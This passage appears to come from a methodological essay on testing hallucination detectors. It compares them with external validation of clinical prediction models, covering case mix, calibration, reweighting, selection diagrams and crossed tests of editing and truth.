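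Much of the difference may come from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could partly detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

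Results also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external results ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

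Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Each health system had fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well an unchanged model would transfer.

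Even after this fine-tuning, health systems needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. The positive predictive value at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

Case-control studies of diagnostic tests resemble datasets of injected errors. Researchers recruit some people known to have a disease and others known not to have it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the healthiest of the healthy, which inflates specificity. A cohort study instead takes everyone with, for example, the same symptoms and then finds out who has the disease, so it includes the mild and ambiguous cases that make diagnosis difficult.

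Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured the inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = (sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1, and better tests have higher values. Across 184 studies of 218 tests, Lijmer and colleagues found that studies that recruited patients and controls separately had a DOR 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

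A threefold difference in diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) can reflect a fairly small difference in sensitivity and specificity. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a DOR of 16, while a test with about 87% for both has a DOR of 48.

A later analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, gave a higher but much less certain figure: studies with severe cases and healthy controls had a diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times as high, based on only five studies, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* found consistent evidence that the case-control design affects results.

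Injected errors seem to cause much greater inflation. Goyal and Durrett's detectors for CNN/Daily Mail summaries had a balanced accuracy of about 95% on errors injected by rules and 75% on natural errors. If sensitivity equals specificity in both cases, the diagnostic odds ratios are 361 and 9, a fortyfold difference. One likely reason is that the detectors were also trained on injected errors and could learn to recognise them, whereas a blood test isn't trained on the patients in the study that evaluates it.

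Early AI systems for detecting COVID-19 are a closer parallel because they did learn from such data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a common approach by combining 408 images of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 images of other patients from the NIH. All the COVID-19 images therefore came from different sources than the other images, just as all the false examples in a dataset of injected errors, and none of the true ones, come from the error-writing procedure.

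DeGrave and colleagues' networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. To check whether the networks used irrelevant clues, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from one region, also did poorly elsewhere, so collecting both classes from similar places didn't solve the problem.

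External testing can miss shortcuts too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in both datasets. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both, a network that relies on it will pass the external test. HalluPeer's cross-generator test has the same weakness, because machine editing distinguishes the false sentences whichever model does the editing.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

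TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, including those that use machine learning. It is meant to give readers enough detail to judge and repeat a study, though a complete report can still describe a badly designed one. According to Van Calster and colleagues, researchers following the TRIPOD guidelines should define every predictor and make the model available so that others can test it. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their study of the Epic model.

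PROBAST+AI is for judging whether the design and analysis are likely to bias the results. It builds on an earlier tool, PROBAST, whose questions Riley and colleagues recommend for choosing validation data. Several of the original questions would expose problems in hallucination datasets:

- *Did the researchers determine the outcome in a similar way for everyone?* In HaluEval's question-answering part, an answer counts as right because it came from an older dataset, and as wrong because ChatGPT had instructions to write a wrong one.
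- *Did they keep the predictors out of the definition of the outcome?* In one test on TRIVIA+, the detector and the model that supplied the labels used the same basic prompt.
- *Did they determine the outcome without knowledge of the predictors?* The HalluPeer experts met a related requirement, since they labelled the real reviews without seeing any detector's output.
- *Will all the predictors be available when people use the model?* A detector that compares an answer with the known right answer fails this, because nobody has the right answer in ordinary use.

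### Where the comparison with detectors breaks down

Most of these clinical ideas have a counterpart in hallucination detection:

| Clinical research | Hallucination detection |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Performance on new examples from the same generation procedure |
| Temporal validation | Test on answers from a later version of the language model |
| Geographic validation | Test on the same task at another company, with its own documents |
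| Domain validation | Test on another task, such as summaries instead of answers to questions |
| Different measurement methods | Different labelling rules or annotators |
| Traces of the scanner or hospital | Answer length, writing style or prompt format |
| Clear cases and healthy controls | Injected errors and untouched correct texts |
| Cohort of patients with the same symptoms | All answers from a period of ordinary use, labelled afterwards |

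But even the sickest patients that investigators choose for a case-control study have the real disease, whereas a program can inject an error that no language model would make, such as a football coach called "Bordeaux". Lijmer and colleagues' threefold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much injected errors inflate a detector's score. Manufacturing examples also has an advantage, because a developer can write a true and a false version of the same sentence, while a doctor can't X-ray the same patient with and without pneumonia on the same day.

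Language models also change faster than patients do. EuroSCORE became steadily less accurate over a decade, but companies replace language models within months, and a new prompt can change a chatbot's errors immediately. Wong and colleagues published their study of Epic's new sepsis model about four years after Epic released it. A detector study that took as long would describe errors from a language model that few people still used. A program can collect thousands of answers from a new model in a day, but labelling them is slow.

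Medicine often has an outcome that everyone accepts, such as death within 30 days, but other outcomes are less clear. When seven radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52, and the median kappa between pairs was 0.59. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria for sepsis don't fully match doctors' reviews of patient records. Hallucination is more like pneumonia or sepsis than like death, and researchers also disagree about its definition. A detector can therefore do worse in an external validation just because the new annotators followed a different rule.

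## How can a fall in performance be traced to its cause?

A detector can score worse on new data because the errors there are harder to spot, because they are rarer (as in He and colleagues' tests on real software), or because the features it relied on no longer correlate with falsehood. Only the third cause supports the claim that the detector learned the procedure that generated its training examples, though a different labelling rule could also break that correlation.

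The cause also determines the remedy. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained models to predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained on West Virginia data was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Much of the loss occurred because the relation between the model's inputs and employment was different in Maryland. People there have more education, and the researchers had left education out of the data. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

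Another model was trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was 69% accurate on the general population. The mix of ages differed between the two groups, so the researchers retrained the model on the same data with more weight on older people, which raised its accuracy to 80%.

### Comparing the two samples

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes three steps. Researchers first measure how closely the new sample resembles the development sample, then measure the model's performance on the new sample, and then interpret that performance in light of the resemblance. A good score means more if the samples clearly differ.

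The first step is to pool the two samples and train a second model, the membership model, to tell which sample each patient came from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. If the membership model's AUROC is near 0.5, the samples are almost indistinguishable.

They tried this on a model that predicts whether a patient has a blood clot in a leg vein, using seven patient characteristics and a blood test:

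| Sample | Patients | Had a clot | Membership AUROC | Clot model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2 | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3 (hospital patients) | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The patients in the first validation sample closely resembled the development patients, so the result mainly shows reproducibility. The patients in the other two samples differed more, yet the model ranked them better. Debray and colleagues had expected this because the model's scores were more spread out in those samples, and patients whose risks differ widely are easier to rank.

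A membership model for text would compare injected errors with natural ones. A powerful classifier could probably tell them apart almost every time, just as the X-ray network could identify the hospital. That would show that the samples differ, but not whether the detector uses the difference. A membership model with a few meaningful features, such as length, task and type of error, would be easier to interpret. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) similarly suggests applying its method to text through interpretable concepts or compact numerical summaries, and notes that analyzing text directly needs more work.

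### What score should the new cases give?

The second and third steps need a standard of comparison. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate the effect of case mix from the effect of a faulty model. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to compute the benchmark for AUROC:

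1. Run the unchanged model on every new case and record the predicted probabilities.
2. Set the real outcomes aside and draw an artificial outcome for each case. A case with a predicted probability of 30% has a 30% chance of a positive outcome.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the predictions against the artificial outcomes, repeat at least 100 times and average the results.

The average is the AUROC the model would have on these cases if its probabilities were exactly right. The difference between the development AUROC and the benchmark reflects case mix, and any remaining difference between the benchmark and the actual AUROC reflects faults in the model. (*A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (2016) replaces the random draws with a formula.)

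A change in case mix can lower a detector's AUROC even if its probabilities remain correct. Suppose a detector correctly gives half the texts a 90% probability of error and the other half 10%. Its AUROC is 0.90. If the next batch is more ambiguous and the correct probabilities for the two halves are 60% and 40%, its AUROC falls to 0.60.

In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, a model had an AUROC of 0.92 on both the old and the new patients, but the benchmark for the new patients was 0.96 because they were more varied. The predictors had become less informative, and the easier case mix had offset the loss. In another simulation, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was 0.88 to 0.89, so case mix explained essentially the whole drop.

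They found the same patterns in real data on deaths after brain injury. Their model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. It scored 0.72 in one of the other studies, where the benchmark was 0.77, and 0.68 in another, where the benchmark was 0.69. The model had a higher AUROC in the study where it scored 0.72, but it fell 0.05 short of the benchmark there, compared with 0.01 in the other study.

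A significance test on the change in AUROC doesn't identify the cause of a fall. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* (Wang and Lee, 2015) proposed shuffling patients between the two samples, retraining the model many times and checking how often its AUROC is lower than the actual one. In Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the test was significant in only 1% to 3% of samples when the predictors had weakened, but in 18% to 39% when only the case mix had changed.

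The benchmark assumes that the detector's probabilities are correct, so it can miss a serious flaw in a hallucination detector. Suppose a detector has learned from HaluEval that long answers are wrong, and it gives every long answer a 95% probability of error. If a chatbot writes only long answers, they all get the same score, so the benchmark and the actual AUROC are both 0.5. The comparison would attribute the whole drop to case mix, even though the detector had learned nothing except length. A calibration check is also needed because the detector's probabilities would still be badly wrong.

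### Calibration intercept and slope

Debray and colleagues check calibration with two numbers. They convert each predicted probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit this equation to the new data:

log-odds of a real error = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

With *b* fixed at 1, a negative intercept *a* means that the predictions are too high overall, and a positive one means that they are too low. When the researchers estimate *b* as well, it is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope of 0 means that the predictions don't help distinguish texts that contain errors from those that don't.

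If errors become rarer but nothing else about the errors or the correct texts changes, the true log-odds of an error fall by the same amount for every text. When the share of texts with errors drops from half to 2%, the log-odds change by ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9. A text that the detector scores at 90% then has only a 16% chance of containing an error. The slope stays at 1 and AUROC doesn't change, so subtracting 3.9 from every predicted log-odds corrects the probabilities.

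*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a real case close to this pattern, using a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In a new group of patients, where the condition was less common, the model ranked patients about as well as it had in the development data (AUROC 0.718, compared with 0.708). The calibration slope was 1.13, but the intercept was −1.04, so the model overestimated their risk.

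A model can have a good calibration intercept but a poor calibration slope. Riley and colleagues' heart attack model had an intercept of 0.019 but a slope of 0.72, which is consistent with its overestimates of risk for high-risk patients. Debray and colleagues write that a slope below 1 usually means overfitting, but can also mean that the predictors have different effects in the new sample. A detector that relied on a shortcut missing from the new sample could show the same pattern.

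| What changed | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rarer | Same | Negative | Near 1 |
| Cases are harder to tell apart, but the probabilities are still right | Falls to the benchmark | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| The features predict errors less well | Usually below the benchmark | Can go either way | Usually below 1 |

The detector that learned only length shows why the size of the intercept matters. Suppose half of its training examples contained an error, but only 20% of the chatbot's answers do. The lower error rate alone would give an intercept of about −1.4. But the detector gives every answer a 95% probability of error, so the intercept is −4.3, and the lower error rate can't explain the remaining −2.9.

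The clot model's first validation sample is a milder example. The patients' recorded characteristics closely matched those of the development patients, but clots were less common, and the intercept was −0.52. Something the model didn't include must have differed. Predictions can therefore be wrong even when a membership model shows that two samples are alike.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains why AUROC and calibration often change separately. AUROC depends on how the features are distributed among people with and without the outcome, while calibration depends on how likely the outcome is given the features. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms, so a hospital where the disease is more common should have the same AUROC but different calibration. In prognosis, characteristics such as age influence a later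 outcome, so a different mix of patients should leave calibration alone but change AUROC.

Data on 342 heart disease models fit the prediction about AUROC. In 1,170 external validations, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is shaky. Van Amsterdam adds that if neither AUROC nor calibration changes, the two settings probably weren't different enough to test the model.

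### An invented example

Calibration and benchmarks need probabilities, but many detectors only flag a text or pass it. With these detectors, researchers can still separate case mix from other causes if they sort the errors by type. The numbers in this example are invented.

A developer tests a detector on two types of injected error. The detector catches 95% of entity swaps, such as a wrong name, and 55% of unsupported inferences, where the text draws a conclusion the source doesn't allow. Entity swaps make up 90% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones.

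| Test | Entity swaps | Unsupported inferences | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | 90% of errors | 10% of errors | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91 |
| Natural errors, predicted | 20% of errors | 80% of errors | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63 |
| Natural errors, observed | 20% of errors | 80% of errors | 0.45 |

Sensitivity fell by 0.46. The change in the mix of error types accounts for 0.91 − 0.63 = 0.28 of the fall, which would have happened even if the detector had caught each type as often as before. The remaining 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18 comes from the detector catching errors of the same type less often. The rarity of errors has no effect, because sensitivity is calculated only from texts that contain errors.

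*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general formula for this split. The formula applies the old performance on each kind of case to the new mix of cases, then adds the change in performance on each kind, averaged over the new mix.

The order of the two calculations matters. Suppose the detector's sensitivity to natural errors is 0.65 for entity swaps and 0.40 for unsupported inferences, which also gives 0.45 overall. Changing the sensitivities before the mix would attribute 0.285 of the drop to failure within types and 0.175 to the mix, nearly the reverse of the result from changing the mix first. Changing the mix first is more useful here because it compares the observed score with what the developer could have predicted from the injected errors.

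Small samples make the split uncertain. If the developer had 1,000 injected errors and 100 natural ones, the 95% interval for the 0.18 would run from about 0.06 to 0.30. With 25 natural errors, the interval would include zero. Part of the uncertainty comes from the injected set, because unsupported inferences account for 80% of the prediction but make up only 100 of the 1,000 injected errors.

The 0.18 also doesn't directly measure shortcut learning, because errors of the same type can differ in difficulty. "Bordeaux" and "McGill University" both came from entity swaps, but "Bordeaux" is much easier to catch. If the developer divided entity swaps into obvious and subtle ones, some of the 0.18 might turn out to be case mix. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on natural errors than on injected ones of the same type, although it hadn't trained on the injected errors. A drop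 within types is therefore stronger evidence of shortcut learning if an untrained judge doesn't show a similar drop on the same two sets.

### Selection diagrams

The prediction of 0.63 depends on the assumption that the detector catches natural errors of each type as often as injected ones. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduced selection diagrams to make assumptions of this kind explicit. A causal diagram has arrows from causes to effects. A selection diagram adds an S node pointing to each variable whose value might be determined differently in the two populations. If no S node points to a variable, the researcher is claiming that its value is determined the same way in both.

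In their example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's ages:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means the researchers assign treatment *x*, *z* is age, the sum runs over all ages, and the asterisk marks New York. The prediction of 0.63 is the same kind of sum, with error type in place of age.

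Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect the outcome, but they correlate with age. If New Yorkers differ in skills because they are older, the researchers need to adjust for age. If ages are the same in both cities and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the treatment works equally well in both and any adjustment would introduce an error. The data on skills can look identical in both situations, so the researchers need to know how the difference arose.

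Error type has a similar limitation. A detector responds to the words in front of it, and a label such as "entity swap" only partly indicates what those words are like. This is a selection diagram for false statements, where the two populations are injected and natural errors:

```
   [S1]                [S2]
     |                   |
     v                   v
Error type  ------->  Wording  ------->  Flag or no flag
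```

S1 is there because a developer chooses the types of injected error, while the types of natural error depend on what the language model gets wrong. S2 is there because a program or a prompted model puts an injected error into a finished text, while a natural error arises as the model writes. No S node points to the flag, because the same detector runs on both. (If the natural errors also came from different source documents, the diagram would need a node for the documents.)

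With S2, errors of the same type can still differ in wording, which can change whether the detector flags them. The developer would therefore have to compare errors with similar wording as well. Without S2, averaging over error types would predict the sensitivity correctly, but removing S2 from the diagram would mean claiming that injected and natural errors of the same type are equally easy for the detector to catch, which the *DetailVerifyBench* results make hard to believe.

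Adding true statements complicates the diagram. In a dataset of injected errors, the developer usually decides that a text will be false before the procedure writes it, so the label influences the text. In ordinary use, the model writes the text first, and the label depends on whether the source supports it. Pearl and Bareinboim note that populations with opposite causal directions need a more elaborate kind of diagram. Their paper also covers only differences that arise naturally, not those that come from how researchers design a sample. Van Amsterdam's rules for AUROC and calibration don't apply either, because they assume the same causal direction in both settings.

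### When can reweighting replace new labels?

Unlabelled chatbot answers are much easier to get than labelled ones. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show how to estimate a model's performance in a new population from labelled data in the old population and unlabelled data in the new one. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case with features *x* comes from each population, then give every labelled case this weight:

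weight = P(new population | *x*) / P(old population | *x*)

The weighted estimate gives more weight to cases that are more typical of the new population. In one simulation, a model's mean squared error in the new population was 45.8. The estimate from the old population was 22.5 without weighting and 45.8 with it. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) extends the approach to specificity and positive predictive value.

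In the invented example, each entity swap would get a weight of 20/90, or 0.22, and each unsupported inference a weight of 80/10, or 8. The weighted sensitivity is again 0.63. But the developer must find and sort natural errors to learn the 20:80 mix, so weighting by error type still requires labels. Weighting by features that every text has, such as length or task, wouldn't require them.

The method is valid when cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations, and every kind of case in the new population could also occur in the old one. Statisticians call the second condition positivity, or overlap.

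It is hard to satisfy both conditions at once with injected errors. If the only feature is length, injected and natural text can overlap, but the chance of an error at a given length differs between them. In HaluEval's question-answering data, about nine in ten answers of 25 characters or more are wrong, which wouldn't be true of a reasonably good chatbot. If the features are the complete answer and its source, the first condition holds as long as the labelling rule stays the same, because whether a source supports a statement doesn't depend on who wrote it, but hardly any natural text has a counterpart in the injected data.

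Cai and colleagues found a similar trade-off with satellite images. They examined a method that trains a network to produce similar features for old and new images. The method reduced the part of the fall in performance that came from differences in the features, but increased the part that came from a change in how the features relate to the correct answer. Accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training.

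Overlap fails completely when the injected set lacks a kind of natural error, such as the invented events that rule-based swaps rarely produce. Suppose that 15% of natural errors are entity swaps, 60% are unsupported inferences and 25% are invented events, and that the injected set contains no invented events. Reweighting cannot correct for this because there are no examples of invented events to weight. Even if the detector catches the first two types as often as before, its overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.47, if it misses every invented event, to 0.72, if it catches them all. A program that reweighted only the available types would still report 0.63, without indicating that it had left out a quarter of the errors.

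When the developer also has labelled natural errors, Cai and colleagues' method can reveal a lack of overlap between injected and natural texts. It gives the most weight to cases that a classifier can't confidently assign to either the old or the new data, and compares the model's performance on those cases in the two datasets. It then splits the total drop into three parts: a greater share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation between features and outcome among the shared cases, and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. If the classifier can always tell injected texts from natural ones, there are no shared cases, and the method can't determine whether the relation changed.

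Developers can check for overlap without labels, although *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) warns that this is difficult when there are many features. Testing the other condition, that similar cases have the same chance of each outcome in both populations, requires outcomes from the new population. For a hallucination detector, those outcomes are labels on natural text, which reweighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

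## What held-out evidence would show that a detector generalises?

A developer can't learn from unlabelled text how a detector treats natural errors, so they eventually have to test it on new labelled examples. These can differ from the training data in their source texts, in the model and prompt that produced the errors, or in whether the errors are injected or natural. A good score is evidence only against shortcuts that would have failed on the changed examples.

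### Six kinds of held-out test

Clinical researchers already separate tests on similar patients from tests on different ones. The finer ranking in this table is a proposal for hallucination detectors, not an established standard. It runs from weakest to strongest evidence, and each test includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Test data | A good score rules out that the detector only... | Strongest claim it supports |
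|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same procedure | memorised its training examples | It works on further examples made the same way |
| New source texts | learned particular documents or topics | It works on the same kinds of injected error in other documents |
| A new generator model | recognises one model's writing | It works when other models follow the same instructions |
| New error types and a new prompt | learned the results of one set of instructions | It carries over from one way of injecting errors to another |
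| Natural errors from one system | recognises injection | It works on that system's output from the period tested |
| Natural errors from several systems, collected later | learned one system's habits | It will probably work on similar systems, within the range of the results |

A good score here is well above what an evidence-blind baseline achieves with the same training and test data. Without that comparison, a shortcut such as answer length in HaluEval could carry over to the test data unnoticed.

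Some tests span two rows. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, GPT-4o injected all the training errors, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both injected errors into the test set. Only the Gemini errors come from a new generator, so a single score for the whole test set would mix two kinds of evidence. Both models followed the same injection strategies, so the Gemini errors don't test whether a detector generalises to a new prompt.

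Developers don't have to run the tests in order. If a detector does well on natural errors from several systems, its score on injected errors hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use it. Tests on injected errors are mainly useful to developers, because they take little effort and help to locate a problem.

### Crossing truth with editing

Natural errors can be harder to spot than injected ones, so a low score on them doesn't prove that a detector learned the injection procedure. A crossed test gives more direct evidence. It contains edited and unedited statements of both kinds, true and false, whereas a dataset of injected errors has no edited true statements or unedited false ones. Statisticians have long used this kind of design, but its routine use for testing hallucination detectors is a proposal.

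In this invented example, two detectors both score 95% on a shared-procedure test. One checks facts, and the other recognises the editing procedure.

| Kind of text | Flagged by the fact-checker | Flagged by the procedure-recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| False, edited (injected error) | 95% | 95% |
| True, unedited | 5% | 5% |
| False, unedited (natural error) | 95% | 5% |
| True, edited (truth-preserving edit) | 5% | 95% |

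The first two rows, which make up the shared-procedure test, don't distinguish the detectors. On natural errors and truth-preserving edits, the fact-checker's balanced accuracy is still 95%, but the procedure-recogniser's is 5% because it misses 95% of the natural errors and flags 95% of the truth-preserving edits.

Real detectors are likely to fall somewhere in between. Let FE, FU, TE and TU be the shares of texts that a detector flags among false edited, false unedited, true edited and true unedited statements. Then

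effect of falsehood = ((FE − TE) + (FU − TU)) / 2

effect of editing = ((FE − FU) + (TE − TU)) / 2

The two effects add up to FE − TU, the only difference that a shared-procedure test can measure. This difference is 90 points for both invented detectors, but it comes entirely from falsehood for the fact-checker and entirely from editing for the procedure-recogniser. A detector that flagged 95% of injected errors, 60% of natural errors, 40% of truth-preserving edits and 5% of untouched true statements would also have a 90-point difference, with 55 points from falsehood and 35 from editing. With 100 texts in each cell, the 95% interval for each effect would be about ±7 points.

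The editing effect can mislead when natural errors are harder to detect than injected ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of injected errors and 60% of natural ones, but flags 5% of true statements, edited or not. The formula gives an editing effect of 17.5 points, even though editing a true statement doesn't change how often the detector flags it. Comparing false alarm rates is therefore a better guide. If a detector flags 40% of truth-preserving edits and 5% of untouched true statements, the difference can't be due to harder errors, because all the statements are true.

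The truth-preserving edits need to have the same traces as the injected errors. The same model should make both, from the same source texts, with prompts that differ only in the instruction to change a fact. If the injected errors turn one-word answers into sentences, the truth-preserving edits must too, or the test won't show whether the detector relies on length.

People should then check every edited statement without knowing which instruction the model received. Otherwise, failed edits like those in Zhang and colleagues' data would make even a perfect fact-checker seem to raise false alarms.

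### Published tests that fill some of the cells

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) came close to a crossed test with the SummEdits benchmark in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. An annotator first confirmed that a summary was faithful to its document. ChatGPT then made many small edits to the summary, and the same annotator labelled each result as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. In a summary about officials and TikTok, for example, changing "forced" to "instructed" left it consistent, while changing "forced" to "not required" did not. Excluding borderline cases, the benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten domains, and 37% of them are consistent.

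Because ChatGPT edited both classes, a detector gains nothing by merely recognising that ChatGPT edited a text. These are the balanced accuracies on SummEdits and on 150 examples from FactCC's rule-based data:

| Detector | FactCC, injected errors | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| QAFactEval | 93.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 91.3% | 82.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 84.3% | 71.3% |
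| People | – | 90.9% |

The two specialised detectors beat GPT-4 on FactCC but trailed it by 17 to 24 points on SummEdits. This reversal fits Laban and colleagues' suspicion that specialised detectors were over-optimised for the quirks of the FactCC task. But over-optimisation may not explain the whole difference, because SummEdits has more varied documents and different kinds of error, and only 25 of the 150 FactCC examples were correct.

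SummEdits has no unedited statements, although its creators had them. ChatGPT wrote the original summaries in five of the domains, and annotators found that 17.8% were inconsistent and threw them out. These were natural errors. Keeping them, along with the approved originals, would have filled the two missing cells at little extra cost. (With 40 documents per domain, there would have been about 36 natural errors, enough for a rough check.)

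A later benchmark, *SummExecEdit* (2024), no longer balances the source of the edits across the two classes. Its 2,120 consistent summaries come from SummEdits, where ChatGPT made the edits, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus produced its 2,121 inconsistent summaries with a different prompt. Every summary contains an edit, but the model that made the edit again predicts the label perfectly.

### Contrast sets and corrections

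In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed testing models on contrast sets, which are existing examples edited slightly so that the correct label changes. A common measure is consistency, which *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines as the share of pairs in which a model classifies both the original and the edited example correctly.

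A contrast set can't expose a procedure-recogniser if every edit turns a true statement into a false one. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) describes contrast sets for reading comprehension in which a program replaces the answer with another entity, which is also a common way to inject errors. On such pairs, both invented detectors would have a consistency of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, if their mistakes on the two versions were independent.

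Pairs made by correcting natural errors would distinguish the two detectors. The fact-checker's consistency would still be 90%, but the procedure-recogniser's would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, used corrections of this kind. They took model-written summaries with errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with minimal changes. They also had GPT-4 make harmless edits, such as paraphrases. A good detector should rate the corrected summary as more faithful than the original, and its score should hardly change after a harmless edit.

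GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, came closest to this ideal. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections, while SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to harmless edits. Adding an unrelated but accurate sentence from the source, without fixing the error, often raised a detector's score as much as a real correction did. But people made the corrections and GPT-4 made the harmless edits, so differences in how the detectors scored them may partly reflect who did the editing.

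The judge had a different weakness, which appeared when a source contradicted common knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles along with summaries that were true but unsupported by the altered text. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. A test of faithfulness therefore also needs some sources that conflict with what a model has probably learned.

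Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tried seven kinds of meaning-preserving rewrite on six detectors. The texts were science fiction, court judgments and computer science papers. No detector was completely stable. MiniCheck's scores changed very little overall, but it had trouble with logically equivalent negations, especially in the legal texts. UniEval had trouble with them in all three datasets.

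Stability alone proves little, since a detector that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language models used as judges, therefore checks both whether the verdict stays the same when a rewrite changes only the layout, wording or length, and whether it reverses when a rewrite changes the correct label.

### Leaving out one procedure at a time

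A developer with data from several generation procedures can learn more from it than a single split would reveal. For clinical data from several hospitals, regions or studies, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends internal–external cross-validation:

1. Researchers set one hospital aside.
2. They repeat all the model-building steps on data from the other hospitals.
3. They test the resulting model on the hospital they set aside.
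4. They continue until every hospital has served as the test.

Researchers then build the final model on all the data, as *Developing clinical prediction models* explains. The method is well established in medicine. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of a heart failure study with 871,687 people from 225 general practices.

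Leaving out generation procedures instead of hospitals is a proposal. Each round trains a separate detector, so the results show how well the training method transfers, not how well one finished detector performs. Alpers and Westphal recommend that studies state which of the two they aim to estimate.

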